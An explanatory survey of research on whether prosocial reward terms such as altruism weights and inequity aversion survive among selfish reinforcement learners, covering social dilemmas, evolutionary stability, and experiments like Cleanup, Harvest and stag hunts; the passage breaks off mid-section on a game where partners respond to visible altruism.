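# Whether prosocial reward terms survive among selfish learners

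## What is a prosocial reward term, and what would it mean for one to survive?

Reinforcement learning trains software agents by trial and error. An agent acts, receives a number as its reward, and shifts towards the actions that brought higher rewards. When several agents share an environment, each is usually a selfish learner, meaning that it learns only from its own reward. Selfish learners often end up worse off than they could be, because the action that brings each of them the most reward leaves less for the group. One remedy is to add a prosocial term to each agent's reward that depends on how well the other agents do. The agent then gains when the others do well, or loses when it gets ahead of them, and learns to cooperate where a selfish learner would not.

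A prosocial reward term is easiest to defend when every agent has it. If some agents learn only from their own reward, they may exploit the prosocial ones within a single interaction. And if more successful agents get copied, the prosocial ones may become rarer with each round of copying until none remain. Economists and biologists studied versions of both problems in people and animals decades before anyone trained an agent with a prosocial reward term.

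### Social dilemmas and selfish learners

A social dilemma is a situation in which self-interest conflicts with group interest. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, define it by comparing what cooperators and defectors earn as their numbers vary. Each agent must earn more when all cooperate than when all defect or when it alone cooperates. Defectors must also earn more than cooperators either when most others cooperate (greed) or when most others defect (fear). In their game *Cleanup*, for example, five agents collect apples worth one point each, but apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply, and clearing waste earns nothing.

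The donation game strips this down to two players and one decision. A cooperator pays a cost c and its partner receives a benefit b, with b larger than c; a defector pays nothing and gives nothing. With b = 3 and c = 1, one player earns:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | −1 |
| Defect | 3 | 0 |

Defecting earns one point more than cooperating whatever the other player does, but two defectors get 0 each, while two cooperators get 2 each. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that when self-interested reinforcement learners play this game once, mutual defection is the only outcome in which each does the best it can against the other. Their simulated learners could also get stuck in a mostly cooperative state if they started with optimistic estimates and chose fewer than about 42% of their moves at random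 (for these values of b and c). That state depends on biased estimates of what each action earns, and it disappears with more exploration.

"Selfish" describes only the learners' reward, so selfish learners may still cooperate. Geng and colleagues show that when the same two players meet repeatedly and remember the last round, selfish learners can settle on the cooperative rule win-stay, lose-shift, provided they value the next round's reward at more than c/(b − c) of this round's, which is one half here. A prosocial term therefore matters most where agents lack such repeated interaction or a lasting reputation.

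### Two ways to put others into the reward

An agent's extrinsic reward is the payoff it receives from the environment. A designer can add another term to this reward, so that the agent learns from the sum.

The simplest addition is a share of the other player's payoff. If r₁ is an agent's own extrinsic reward and r₂ its partner's, the agent learns from

u₁ = r₁ + w · r₂

where w is the altruism weight. A selfish agent has w = 0, an agent with w = 1 counts a partner's point as fully as its own, and a negative w amounts to spite. Alger (2023), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, a review of the economic theory, notes that most work on preferences visible to others has used this form.

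In the donation game, cooperating takes c from the agent's own extrinsic reward and adds b to its partner's, so it changes the learned reward by wb − c. That is positive when w exceeds c/b, which is 1/3 here. The change doesn't depend on what the partner does, so an altruist with w = 0.5 cooperates with cooperators and defectors alike. Against a defector, cooperating gives it an extrinsic reward of −1 but a learned reward of −1 + 0.5 × 3 = 0.5, while defecting would give it 0 for both. Training therefore strengthens cooperation even though it lowers the altruist's extrinsic reward, and the altruist will not learn to defect against a selfish partner, however much experience it gets.

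The other common addition penalises inequality. It comes from the economists Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, who wanted to explain why people split money evenly in some laboratory games and drive hard bargains in others. Among N players, player i has the utility

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

with both sums running over the other players j. The α part is envy, a loss for every point by which others are ahead. The β part is guilt, a loss for every point by which the agent itself is ahead. Fehr and Schmidt argued that α is larger than β, meaning that most people mind being behind more than being ahead.

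In this game, an inequity-averse agent is a conditional cooperator, which acts on what it expects its partner to do, whereas the altruist acts the same way whatever its partner does. If the partner cooperates, cooperating gives both players 2, while defecting gives the agent 3 and the partner −1. That gap of 4 reduces the agent's utility from defecting to 3 − 4β, so it cooperates if its guilt weight β is above 1/4. If the partner defects, cooperating yields −1 − 4α and defecting yields 0, so the agent defects whatever the values of α and β.

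In a game like *Cleanup*, two agents rarely eat an apple at the same instant, so a comparison of their momentary rewards would be mostly noise. Hughes and colleagues therefore adapt the formula for learning agents by comparing running totals of reward that fade with time. Their strongest results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. The guilt weight, β, has more effect than its small value suggests, because the penalty applies again at every step for as long as the gap lasts.

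### Learning on one timescale, selection on another

So far, the agent's reward formula has stayed fixed while its behaviour changed. Testing whether a formula survives requires a second, slower process that changes which formulas are common. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) combines the two processes. On the fast timescale, agents played a social dilemma repeatedly and learned from their extrinsic reward plus an added term. On the slow timescale, an evolutionary process copied the added terms of successful agents with small random changes. Each agent played for four million steps before selection, so that selection depended on the behaviour its reward term eventually produced and not on its early behaviour, before it had learned.

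On the slow timescale, success means fitness, the quantity that determines who gets copied. For individual agents, Wang and colleagues measured fitness as a moving average of extrinsic reward, meaning apples collected minus penalties. The added reward term influenced an agent's behavior but didn't count toward its fitness. Huck and Oechssler (1998), in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations*, make the same distinction for people, with subjective utility guiding choices and material payoff alone determining fitness. The copying need not be genetic. Huck and Oechssler have in mind children who take parents or peers as role models, and an engineer who keeps the better-scoring half of a batch of agents is also performing selection.

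Suppose agents play the donation game with random partners in a large population, where a share x are altruists with w above 1/3, who cooperate, and the rest are selfish and defect. Every agent meets a cooperator with probability x and so receives 3x on average. Altruists also give up 1 each time, so they earn 3x − 1 while selfish agents earn 3x. Altruists earn 1.7 and selfish agents 2.7 when nine in ten agents are altruists, and −0.7 and 0.3 when one in ten are. A larger share of altruists raises the average payoff of both types, but altruists earn c less than selfish agents at every x.

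A bigger benefit does not help the altruists. With b = 100, a weight just over 1/100 is enough to produce cooperation, but altruists and selfish agents receive the benefit equally, so it cancels out of the comparison and the gap between them is still c.

How fast the altruists disappear depends on the copying rule. A standard choice is the replicator equation, in which a type grows in proportion to the difference between its payoff and the population average (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026, *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*). The average here is 2x, so the share of altruists changes at the rate −x(1 − x). Starting from 99%, they fall to 1% in about nine units of time, and average extrinsic reward drops from 1.98 to 0.02. Selection on individual payoff can thus lower everyone's reward, including that of the type it favours. Wang and colleagues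 started from the general form of this result, that evolving individual reward weights under uniformly random interaction should not produce altruism, so something in the set-up has to change.

### Invasion and evolutionary stability

A rare type invades when it spreads because its fitness is higher than that of the type already common. The opposite property, resistance to invasion, has a formal definition. Write F(A, B) for the average extrinsic reward that an agent of type A earns when it meets type B. Let nearly everyone be of a resident type R, and let a small share ε belong to a newcomer type M. With random matching, R is evolutionarily stable against M if, for every sufficiently small ε,

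(1 − ε) · F(R, R) + ε · F(R, M) > (1 − ε) · F(M, R) + ε · F(M, M).

The left side is the residents' average, and the right side is the newcomers'. Because ε is tiny, encounters with residents nearly always determine which average is larger. Under Alger's resulting test, the residents resist the newcomers if F(R, R) is larger than F(M, R), and do not if it is smaller. If the two are equal, the residents resist only when F(R, M) is larger than F(M, M).

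A selfish newcomer can invade a population of altruists, because it earns 3 from an altruist while two altruists earn only 2 each from one another. If the roles are reversed, the selfish population holds, because its members earn 0 from one another and a lone altruist earns −1.

Now let the residents have w = 0.5 and the newcomers w = 0.9. Both weights exceed 1/3, so both types always cooperate and get a payoff of 2 in every encounter, and neither can drive out the other. The residents are neutrally stable rather than evolutionarily stable in the strict sense, and the mix of weights can drift by chance. So with the same game, payoffs and residents, a population of altruists is safe from displacement if newcomers can only have weights above 1/3, but open to invasion as soon as one arrives with a weight below 1/3.

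Any claim that a prosocial type is stable is therefore a claim about a stated list of rivals. Alger points out that there is no obvious set of possible preferences in nature, so the researcher has to assume one, and that assumption can decide the result. In *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton revisited a model in which earlier theorists had found a single evolutionarily stable altruism weight, positive in some games and negative in others. The earlier model included only rivals that know their partner's preferences and respond rationally to that partner. DiGiovanni and colleagues added rivals that commit to one fixed action whatever the partner is like, and the old solution was no longer the only stable one. When they also penalised agents for the complexity of their reasoning, within a single game, the only stable type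 was one that always plays the selfish equilibrium action.

### Losing to a selfish partner without dying out

An agent is exploited when its own cooperation causes it to earn less extrinsic reward than a selfish co-player in a single encounter, as when an altruist gets −1 and its partner gets 3. Whether a type of agent is displaced depends on how its members' average reward across all their encounters compares with the rival type's average. A type can therefore spread even if its members are exploited in every encounter with a selfish partner, provided they earn enough in their other encounters.

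For altruists to earn more on average than selfish agents, they have to meet one another more often than they would by chance, which biologists and economists call assortment. Suppose altruists are rare, yet half of an altruist's partners are altruists too, while selfish agents nearly always meet each other. An altruist earns 2 with another altruist and −1 with a selfish agent, so its average is 0.5, while the selfish average is close to 0. Altruists therefore increase, even though each one still earns four points less than its partner whenever it meets a selfish agent.

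Hughes and colleagues concede that their guilt-driven agents are "quite exploitable", because cooperation in *Cleanup* needed a group in which nearly all members had the guilt term. This is evidence that agents with the term can be exploited, but it doesn't show whether the term would survive, since the experiments did not let reward terms compete to be copied. They also left open whether evolution would produce inequity aversion in learning agents.

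### Letting preferences evolve

Classical evolutionary game theory treats an inherited trait as a strategy, such as "always share", which spreads or dies out. In the indirect evolutionary approach, agents instead inherit preferences, choose the actions that best serve them, and reproduce or get copied according to their material payoffs. Huck and Oechssler credit the approach to the economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari, who proposed it in 1992; Alger traces the literature to them and to Robert Frank. Biologists have built similar two-level models. In *A theory for the evolution of other-regard integrating proximate and ultimate perspectives*, Akçay, Van Cleve and colleagues (2009) first work out how animals with given objectives interact, then look for the objectives that are evolutionarily stable. More recently, Salahshour and Couzin (2025) model how altruism can evolve in a community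 of rational agents.

A taste for giving up payoff can spread because it can change what other agents do, as Huck and Oechssler's model shows. A proposer divides two units, offering the responder either an even split or a small amount ε. Some responders care only about material payoff and accept any offer. Others, the vengeful type, get extra satisfaction from rejecting ε, which leaves both players with nothing. The responder loses ε by rejecting, while the proposer loses almost two units. In a population smaller than 2/ε (20 agents if ε is 0.1), the vengeful type earns more on average wherever unfair offers persist, and its share grows until fair offers are the best choice for everyone. Huck and Oechssler assume only that players know how common each type is, whereas Güth and Yaari had assumed that players can recognise one another's preferences.

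In the donation game, a plain altruism weight cannot influence a selfish partner in this way. A selfish player's best action is to defect against anybody, so it defects even when it can see that its partner is altruistic. The indirect approach therefore leads to the same conclusion as the classical one. An altruism weight has a better chance of surviving in games where a player's best action depends on what the partner will do.

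A population of reinforcement learners fits the indirect scheme closely. The reward formula is the inherited preference, and training turns it into behaviour. Alger argues for studying preferences and not just strategies because preferences still guide behaviour in entirely new situations. The same argument applies to a reward formula, which can still shape what an agent learns when it meets an unfamiliar co-player. The fit is weakest at the step from preference to behaviour. Economic models usually assume that agents play an equilibrium, where each does the best it can by its own preferences given what the others do. Learners reach an equilibrium slowly if at all, and they can stop partway, as with the half-explored cooperation that Geng and colleagues found.

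## Do selfish learners exploit prosocial ones in experiments?

An altruist in the donation game earns less than a selfish partner in every encounter, and further training does not help it. Results vary more in experiments with learning agents in richer games. When one agent's work benefits the others, the more prosocial agents tend to earn less. When a selfish agent does best by matching a cooperative partner, one prosocial learner can raise both its own earnings and its partner's. An agent with envy in its reward can make selfish groupmates hold back, but the whole group ends up much worse off. The evidence is weaker than it looks because the best-known of these experiments measured results for the group, not for each type of agent.

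### Cleanup and Harvest

Hughes and colleagues ran their 2018 experiments in two games, *Cleanup* and *Harvest*. In both, five agents move around a grid. Each agent sees the 15 × 15 cells around it, and every apple is worth 1 point.

*Cleanup* is a public goods game, meaning that some agents have to give something up to provide a resource everyone can use. Apples grow only if somebody cleans the river. On each time step, new waste appears in the river with probability 0.5, until waste covers 40% of it. Apples grow more slowly as the waste builds up, and eventually stop growing. Each episode starts with too much waste for apples to grow.

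In *Harvest*, agents cooperate by leaving some apples unpicked, which takes no work. An apple's chance of growing back on each step depends on how many uneaten apples remain within two cells: 5% with three or more, 2% with two, 0.5% with one, and zero with none. If agents strip a patch bare, it therefore stays bare until the episode ends, after 1,000 steps. Each agent earns most in the short run by picking fast, but the group earns most over the episode if its members leave some apples alone.

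Agents in both games can also fire a fining beam at one another. A hit deducts 1 point from the user and 50 from the target, and a miss deducts nothing. Each hit removes as many points as 51 apples are worth, but the user gains 49 points relative to the target.

To check that the games were social dilemmas, Hughes and colleagues trained agents in forced roles. In *Cleanup*, they removed some agents' ability to clean and gave the others a small share of the group's reward to keep them cleaning. In *Harvest*, they stopped some agents from picking where apples were sparse. The results confirmed the conflict of interest. In *Cleanup*, an agent earns more by staying in the orchard as long as some agents clean the river. The *Cleanup* experiment is close to a direct test of exploitation, since the cleaners had a prosocial reward term and the free-riders did not. But the free-riders couldn't clean,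 so it doesn't show what selfish learners would do if they had the choice.

### What guilt and envy did

In the main experiments, every agent could choose freely, and some had a guilt or envy penalty. Hughes and colleagues updated the running totals behind these penalties at every step t for every player j:

eⱼ(t) = γλ · eⱼ(t − 1) + rⱼ(t)

Here rⱼ(t) is the reward player j earned at step t, and γλ is a number below 1 that makes older rewards count for less. If γλ were 0.9, an apple eaten ten steps ago would still count for about a third of a point. Agents could observe everyone's running total.

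Hughes and colleagues tested guilt and envy separately and compared the results with those of selfish groups that used the same learning algorithm. They measured the group's total reward, how equally its members shared it, and how late in the episode rewards arrived on average (a sign that apples had lasted). In *Cleanup*, they also measured how much waste the agents removed.

Selfish learners failed in both *Cleanup* and *Harvest*. In *Cleanup*, groups of five guilty agents earned a high total reward, with two of the five settling into cleaning large amounts of waste. Envy did not help in that game. In *Harvest*, giving all five agents guilt improved results slightly, but envy improved them much more, even when only one agent in five had it.

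The difference comes from the behavior each penalty encourages. A guilty agent in *Cleanup* can reduce its penalty fastest by cleaning, because that grows apples for others to eat. In *Harvest*, the guilt penalty depends on the exact layout of the apples, which changes quickly, so it gives only a noisy signal about when to hold back. Envy encourages agents to fine others with the beam. If an envious agent with α = 5 is ten points behind each of its four groupmates, its envy penalty is 50. Fining one of them puts it ahead of that agent, but it loses a point by firing and falls eleven points behind the other three, so the penalty drops to 41.25. After subtracting the lost point, the agent's learned reward is 7.75 higher than if it had not fired, even though its extrinsic reward is lower.

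A selfish agent that gets fined right after picking too much learns to pick less, which is all that *Harvest* requires. In *Cleanup*, a fine may discourage staying in the orchard but does not make cleaning more attractive. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt penalty in *Cleanup* or the envy penalty in *Harvest*, the benefit disappeared.

Envy kept the apples growing in *Harvest*, but the group lost so much reward to fines from the beam that its total reward improved by much less than its apple harvest. Guilt didn't cause this loss, but it worked only when most or all of the group had it.

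An argument in the paper's appendix helps explain why guilt needs company. Suppose that, in the short run, a defector earns one point more than a cooperator, and that a share q of a large group cooperates. A guilty defector is one point ahead of each cooperator and level with each defector, so its penalty is βq. The penalty outweighs the extra point only if q is above 1/β. With β = 2, guilt makes cooperation worthwhile only once more than half the group cooperates. (β here covers the penalty over the whole period compared, so it is not the 0.05 per step that worked best in training.)

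### Did the guilty agents earn less?

The need for a uniformly guilty group is only indirect evidence that guilty agents are exploitable. Hughes and colleagues used group-level measures, which do not show what a guilty agent earned compared with a selfish groupmate, or what an envious one earned in *Harvest*.

A mixed group in *Cleanup* could fail in two ways. The guilty agents might keep cleaning while the selfish ones eat, which would be exploitation, or they might stop cleaning, so that the river fills with waste and everyone earns almost nothing. The guilt formula makes the second outcome quite plausible in the long run. An agent that cleans while others eat has earned less than they have, so its guilt penalty is zero and it learns from its extrinsic reward alone. It would then have the same reason as a selfish learner to return to the orchard. Guilty agents may therefore lose out for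 a while during training, but not permanently.

One envious agent among four selfish ones could earn either less or more than they do, depending on how often it fires at them and how often they fine it in return. The envious agent gives up reward to police the group, and its groupmates share the benefit of a healthier orchard. But each hit takes 50 times as much reward from the target as from the user.

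A conference reviewer of the paper by Hughes and colleagues pointed out this gap. The reviewer suggested that guilt would make an agent very exploitable if its designer did not control the other agents, and asked for each type's payoffs in mixed populations, since evolution would act on those payoffs.

The paper does include a small test in which guilt lowers an agent's own earnings. Two agents sit in separate rooms, and all the apples start in the left one. The left agent can press a button that sends every apple it hasn't yet eaten to the right. Selfish agents never pressed it. Guilty agents did so significantly more often, although pressing could only reduce their extrinsic reward. The right agent benefited without doing anything, so the test shows that guilty agents were willing to give up reward, but not whether a selfish learner would discover how to exploit that willingness.

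### A selfish partner that follows a prosocial lead

A prosocial learner isn't necessarily at a disadvantage when its selfish partner also gains from cooperating. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, studied a game in which two players each choose between hunting a stag and foraging. In the basic version, each player gets 2 if they hunt together. A player who forages always gets 1, and a player who hunts alone gets less than 1, by an amount the experimenters varied.

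Suppose hunting alone gives a reward of −2. A selfish agent then benefits from hunting only if it thinks the chance of its partner hunting is at least 3/4. For an agent that values its partner's reward as much as its own (w = 1), the threshold is only 3/8, because it also counts the harm to a partner left to hunt alone. Two selfish agents that start out believing the other will hunt half the time therefore both forage, and each becomes more doubtful when it sees the other forage. A prosocial agent with the same initial belief hunts. If it keeps hunting long enough, its selfish partner learns to hunt too, and both get 2 instead of 1.

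Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that in a two-player Stag Hunt, making either player more prosocial widens the range of starting beliefs from which the pair ends up hunting together. In their simulations of the game, making one agent prosocial worked almost as well as making both prosocial, though neither guaranteed success. The prosocial agent's own extrinsic reward went up, so a designer who cared only about that reward could still have reason to make the agent prosocial.

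This advantage shrank in some larger groups. With five agents on a star-shaped network, where four interacted only with the one in the centre, making the central agent prosocial still greatly increased the chance that everyone hunted. When all five interacted with one another, a single prosocial agent had little influence. In a game where the group's success depended on whoever made the least effort, even five prosocial agents coordinated poorly.

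The effect of making one agent prosocial also depended on what the agents experienced while learning. In one grid game, an agent could pick a young plant for 1 point or wait until it matured, when picking it gave both players 2 points. One prosocial agent helped here because random early play often led to mature plants, and its selfish partner easily learned to wait. In another game, a stag chased whichever agent was nearest, and that agent usually met it alone. Even a prosocial learner then learned to keep away, so making just one agent prosocial helped little.

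In the stag hunt, a selfish partner cannot gain by exploiting a hunter, because a forager gets 1 whether or not the other player hunts. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that a prosocial agent may well be exploited in a true social dilemma, and that it does better to play selfishly if its partner cannot adapt. Their results are good evidence that prosociality can benefit an agent among selfish learners, but only in games where cooperating is already a selfish agent's best reply to a cooperator, which is not the case in the donation game or *Cleanup*.

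### Groups with varied social preferences

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, went back to the apple games with larger and more varied populations. They trained 30 agents at a time and drew five at random for each episode of *Cleanup* or *HarvestPatch*, a version of *Harvest* in which the apples grow in separate patches. Each agent had a target for how reward should be divided between itself and the others, expressed as an angle:

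θ = arctan(others' average reward / own reward)

At 45° the others earn the same as the agent on average, and at 60° they earn about 1.7 times as much. The agent loses reward in proportion to the gap between the actual angle and its target. An agent with a target of 90° would ideally leave all the reward to the others. McKee and colleagues call agents with a target of 0° selfish, but these agents are slightly worse than selfish, because their added term makes them lose reward when others do well.

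McKee and colleagues compared populations in which all agents had the same target with populations in which targets varied around an average. They measured equality on a scale from 0, where one agent gets everything, to 1, where all agents get equal shares.

| Population | *HarvestPatch* total reward | *HarvestPatch* equality | *Cleanup* total reward | *Cleanup* equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
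| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Varied, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The populations of pure altruists were highly unequal, although every agent had the same reward formula. Most agents worked for the group, while a few specialised in eating the apples. A prosocial agent can therefore support others to its own detriment even when no learner in the population is selfish.

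McKee and colleagues then looked at individual agents in one varied population for each game, over 100 episodes. Agents with higher targets cleaned more of the river and were more likely to spare the last apple in a patch. They also ended up with less relative to their groupmates. Each extra degree in an agent's target went with about 1.5 more degrees in the actual angle in *HarvestPatch*, and about 2.1 in *Cleanup*. In effect, the less prosocial agents benefited from what the more prosocial ones did. This is the clearest evidence in these games that prosociality leaves an agent worse off than its groupmates, but it comes from a narrow range of agents. Targets in these two populations averaged 75° with a standard deviation of 7.5°, so an agent with a target of 0° would have been ten standard deviations below the mean. The gap between a prosocial agent and a truly selfish one could be much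 larger, or the prosocial agents could have learned to stop working for the selfish one's benefit.

In *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023) found that varied populations learn usefully different behaviour, and that an agent trained to respond as well as possible to this variety sometimes copes better with unfamiliar situations.

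*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) tested inequity aversion and other prosocial terms in *Cleanup*, a version of *Harvest*, and a game in which some agents must give up reward to pull a lever so that others can leave a room. The most productive set-ups still often left one agent with almost nothing. Mohamed and colleagues also question the assumption that an agent can read its co-players' rewards. Different manufacturers, for example, have no reason to make their self-driving cars report rewards to one another. The agents in the paper instead learn to predict their own rewards and use the same model to estimate how well others are doing. In *Cleanup*, inequity-averse agents that used these estimates produced more than those given the true rewards, and left the worst-off member with more than twice as much. The experiments used selfish learners only as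 a baseline, so these gains do not show how the prosocial agents would do with a selfish learner in their group.

### Moral rewards against a selfish partner

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, paired selfish learners with prosocial ones. The two agents in each pair played one game for 10,000 rounds, and each could see what both had done in the previous round. One of the games was a prisoner's dilemma in which each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1.

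The selfish agent learned from these payoffs. A utilitarian agent learned from the sum of both players' payoffs, which amounts to an altruism weight of 1. An equality agent got more reward the closer the two payoffs were to each other. A kind agent got 5 points whenever it cooperated, and a norm-following agent lost 5 points whenever it defected against a partner that had cooperated in the previous round.

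These definitions already determine how vulnerable each agent is to a partner that always defects:

| Agent | Learned reward if it cooperates | Learned reward if it defects | Best action | Payoffs (agent, partner) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 1 | 2 | Defect | 2, 2 |
| Utilitarian | 5 | 4 | Cooperate | 1, 4 |
| Kind | 5 | 0 | Cooperate | 1, 4 |
| Equality | 0.4 | 1 | Defect | 2, 2 |
| Norm-following | 0 | 0 | Either | 1, 4 or 2, 2 |

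The utilitarian and kind agents maximize their own rewards by always cooperating, whatever their partner does. A selfish learner facing either of them gets 4 for defecting and 3 for cooperating, so it has an incentive to keep defecting. The equality agent is safe from exploitation because it does best by matching its partner. But mutual defection already gives both players equal payoffs, so the agent has no incentive to cooperate first. The norm-following agent has no incentive to choose either action once its partner has started to defect.

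As in the donation game, comparing payoffs protects an agent from a persistent defector, but a larger altruism weight does not. Tennant and colleagues also write that other types of agents exploited earlier prosocial agents, including those of Hughes and colleagues. The published group totals are not enough to establish this for the guilty agents in *Cleanup*.

*Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024), by the same team, extends the work from pairs to populations. In each population, 16 agents play a prisoner's dilemma over 30,000 episodes. There are nine types of agent: four prosocial, four antisocial (such as one that gets a reward for every defection) and the selfish learner. Each of the nine populations has eight agents of one type and one agent of every other type, so eight of the populations contain only one selfish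 learner. Some of the moral types steered selfish agents towards more cooperation. But agents could choose their partners after seeing everyone's last move, so part of that effect may come from partner choice rather than the reward terms themselves.

### When a few altruists make the total worse

Hill, Brown and Paarporn (2024) show in *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games* that having some altruists can make a population as a whole worse off. They consider a large population of selfish agents, who maximise their own payoff, and altruists, who choose whichever action would raise the population's total payoff.

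In their main example, two cooperators get 21 each and two defectors get 20 each. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator gets 1 and the defector 22. Selfish agents always defect. Cooperating with another cooperator costs an agent 1 point and gives its partner 20, which is a bargain. Cooperating with a defector costs 19 points and gives the partner only 2. If a share u of the population cooperates, the average payoff is

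W(u) = 18u² − 17u + 20

This starts at 20 when nobody cooperates, falls to about 16 when 47% do, and climbs to 21 when everyone does. At the lowest point, the population earns 20% less than it would if everyone were selfish. If altruists make up that 47% and all of them cooperate, they bear the entire loss, earning 10.4 on average while the selfish agents earn 20.9, slightly more than in an all-selfish population.

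The lowest point is an unstable equilibrium, since a few more cooperators would make every altruist want to cooperate and a few fewer would make them all want to defect. But the problem also occurs away from that point. If 60% of the population are altruists and all of them cooperate, the average is only 16.3, yet none has a reason to stop, because each additional cooperator from there raises the total. With these payoffs, the population does better than under universal defection only if cooperating altruists make up more than 94% of it.

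Hill and colleagues prove that altruists can lower the total in this way only if the average payoff curves upwards as cooperation becomes more common, and only if there are enough altruists. The donation game doesn't meet the first condition, because each cooperator adds the same amount however many others cooperate. Games in which cooperation raises payoffs only once many agents join in are more at risk. The result concerns equilibria, so it shows what altruists and selfish agents could settle into, but not how often learning would lead them there.

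### Fixed rewards and changing populations

In the other experiments, as in Hughes and colleagues', each agent's reward terms stayed fixed and higher earners were not copied. McKee and colleagues' finding that more prosocial agents earned less than their groupmates is therefore evidence about exploitation, but it does not show whether selfish agents would displace prosocial ones. An agent in a mostly prosocial group may earn less than its groupmates and still earn far more than anyone in a selfish group, where the river stays dirty.

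Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) object that prosocial reward terms rely on an agent's built-in disposition and "may not be rational to adopt" for independent, self-interested agents. They propose that agents instead sign contracts to hand over part of their actual earnings. Such a contract changes what the agents earn, whereas a prosocial term changes only the reward they learn from. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, two selfish agents that each give more than a quarter of their earnings to the other both do best by cooperating.

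## Does an altruistic weight survive if co-players can see it?

A visible altruism weight cannot change a selfish partner's behavior in the donation game, but it can in games where the partner's best action depends on what it expects the altruist to do. Economists have found that if agents meet at random and cannot see one another's motives, selection works against any altruism weight that lowers an agent's own extrinsic reward. If agents can see one another's motives, a moderate weight can survive in some games, though a weight of 1 still fails in the standard example.

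### Hidden motives

A Nash equilibrium is a set of actions from which no player gains by switching alone. In *Nash equilibrium and the evolution of preferences*, Ely and Yilankaya (2001) applied the indirect evolutionary approach to a population whose members meet at random and cannot see one another's preferences. They showed that if the population's aggregate behaviour is stable, it must be a Nash equilibrium of the game in material payoffs. For learning agents, these payoffs are the extrinsic rewards.

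Suppose the population's behaviour is not an equilibrium. Then some action would earn more extrinsic reward against a typical partner than an action some residents are using. A selfish newcomer will find that action, since it learns only from extrinsic reward. Its partners cannot tell that it is different, so they treat it like everyone else and it keeps the whole gain. They would treat an altruistic newcomer the same way, so it could earn at most as much extrinsic reward as the selfish one.

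The theorem restricts only agents' behaviour, so some altruistic reward terms can survive. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, an altruism weight of 0.2 can persist because it is too small to make an agent cooperate. A hidden altruist is also safe in a stag hunt where everyone already hunts, because hunting together is an equilibrium for selfish agents too. But designers add a prosocial term mostly to get cooperation that selfish agents would not sustain, and that cooperation has no protection when motives are hidden.

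Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001), in *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, reached a similar conclusion about preferences. In their model, a society divides into subgroups that play separately. When preferences are hidden, selfish preferences resist small invasions in essentially any standard environment, and in a large set of environments they prevail from any starting mix. These results require a large number of subgroups, because in a small population an agent can improve its relative position by lowering the payoffs of the few others it competes with. The vengeful responders in Huck and Oechssler's model gained their advantage this way.

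### Selfish agents with wrong beliefs

The argument about hidden motives also assumes that selfish agents know how others behave. *On the Evolution of Preferences* (Gamba, 2011) dropped this assumption and found that hidden altruism could spread. In its model, agents settle into a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each does the best it can given its beliefs and never sees anything that contradicts them. These beliefs can still be wrong about actions nobody has tried.

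Her example is a short centipede game, in which two players take turns to stop or continue:

| Where the game ends | First player gets | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|
| First player stops at once | 1 | 0 |
| Second player stops | 0 | 2 |
| First player stops on its second turn | 3 | 1 |
| Nobody stops | 2 | 4 |

Gamba's altruists maximise the sum of the two payoffs, so they always continue. Her selfish agents start by thinking a partner is unlikely to continue, so they stop at the first opportunity and never find out what the partner would have done.

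Let a share q of the population be altruists, and let each agent play each role half the time. Altruists average 3q and selfish agents average 0.5 + q, so altruists increase when they make up more than a quarter of the population and decline when they make up less.

Selfish reinforcement learners could easily hold such beliefs for a while, since they too know little about actions they have rarely taken. The beliefs would protect the altruists only until the selfish learners found out what those actions earn. In a population of altruists, a selfish agent that experimented would learn to continue in the second role, for a payoff of 4, and to stop on its second turn in the first role, for a payoff of 3. It would average 3.5, compared with 3 for the altruists. Any agent with an incentive to explore therefore threatens the altruists, so such beliefs are a weak basis for keeping a prosocial term.

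### A game in which the partner responds

Visible altruism has a better chance in a game that Bester and Güth (1994), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, used to study the question. Two players each choose a level of effort. A player that chooses a, while its partner chooses a′, earns

a · (k · a′ + m − a)

The number m is the return per unit on a player's first small amount of effort, and the return per unit falls as the player puts in more. The number k measures how the partner's effort affects that return. Each player's effort makes the other's more productive if k is positive and less productive if k is negative.

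An agent with altruism weight w does best, by its own reward, with

a = (m + k · (1 + w) · a′) / 2

When k = 0.5 and m = 1, two selfish agents each choose an effort of 2/3 and earn 0.444. If both chose 1, each would earn 0.5, the most they can earn with equal efforts, but each could then earn more by reducing its own effort.

Now suppose both players know each other's weights and play the resulting equilibrium. An altruist works harder than a selfish agent would. Even an entirely selfish partner anticipates this and works harder too, because the altruist's effort makes the partner's own effort more rewarding. The altruist recovers part of its sacrifice through the partner's extra effort.

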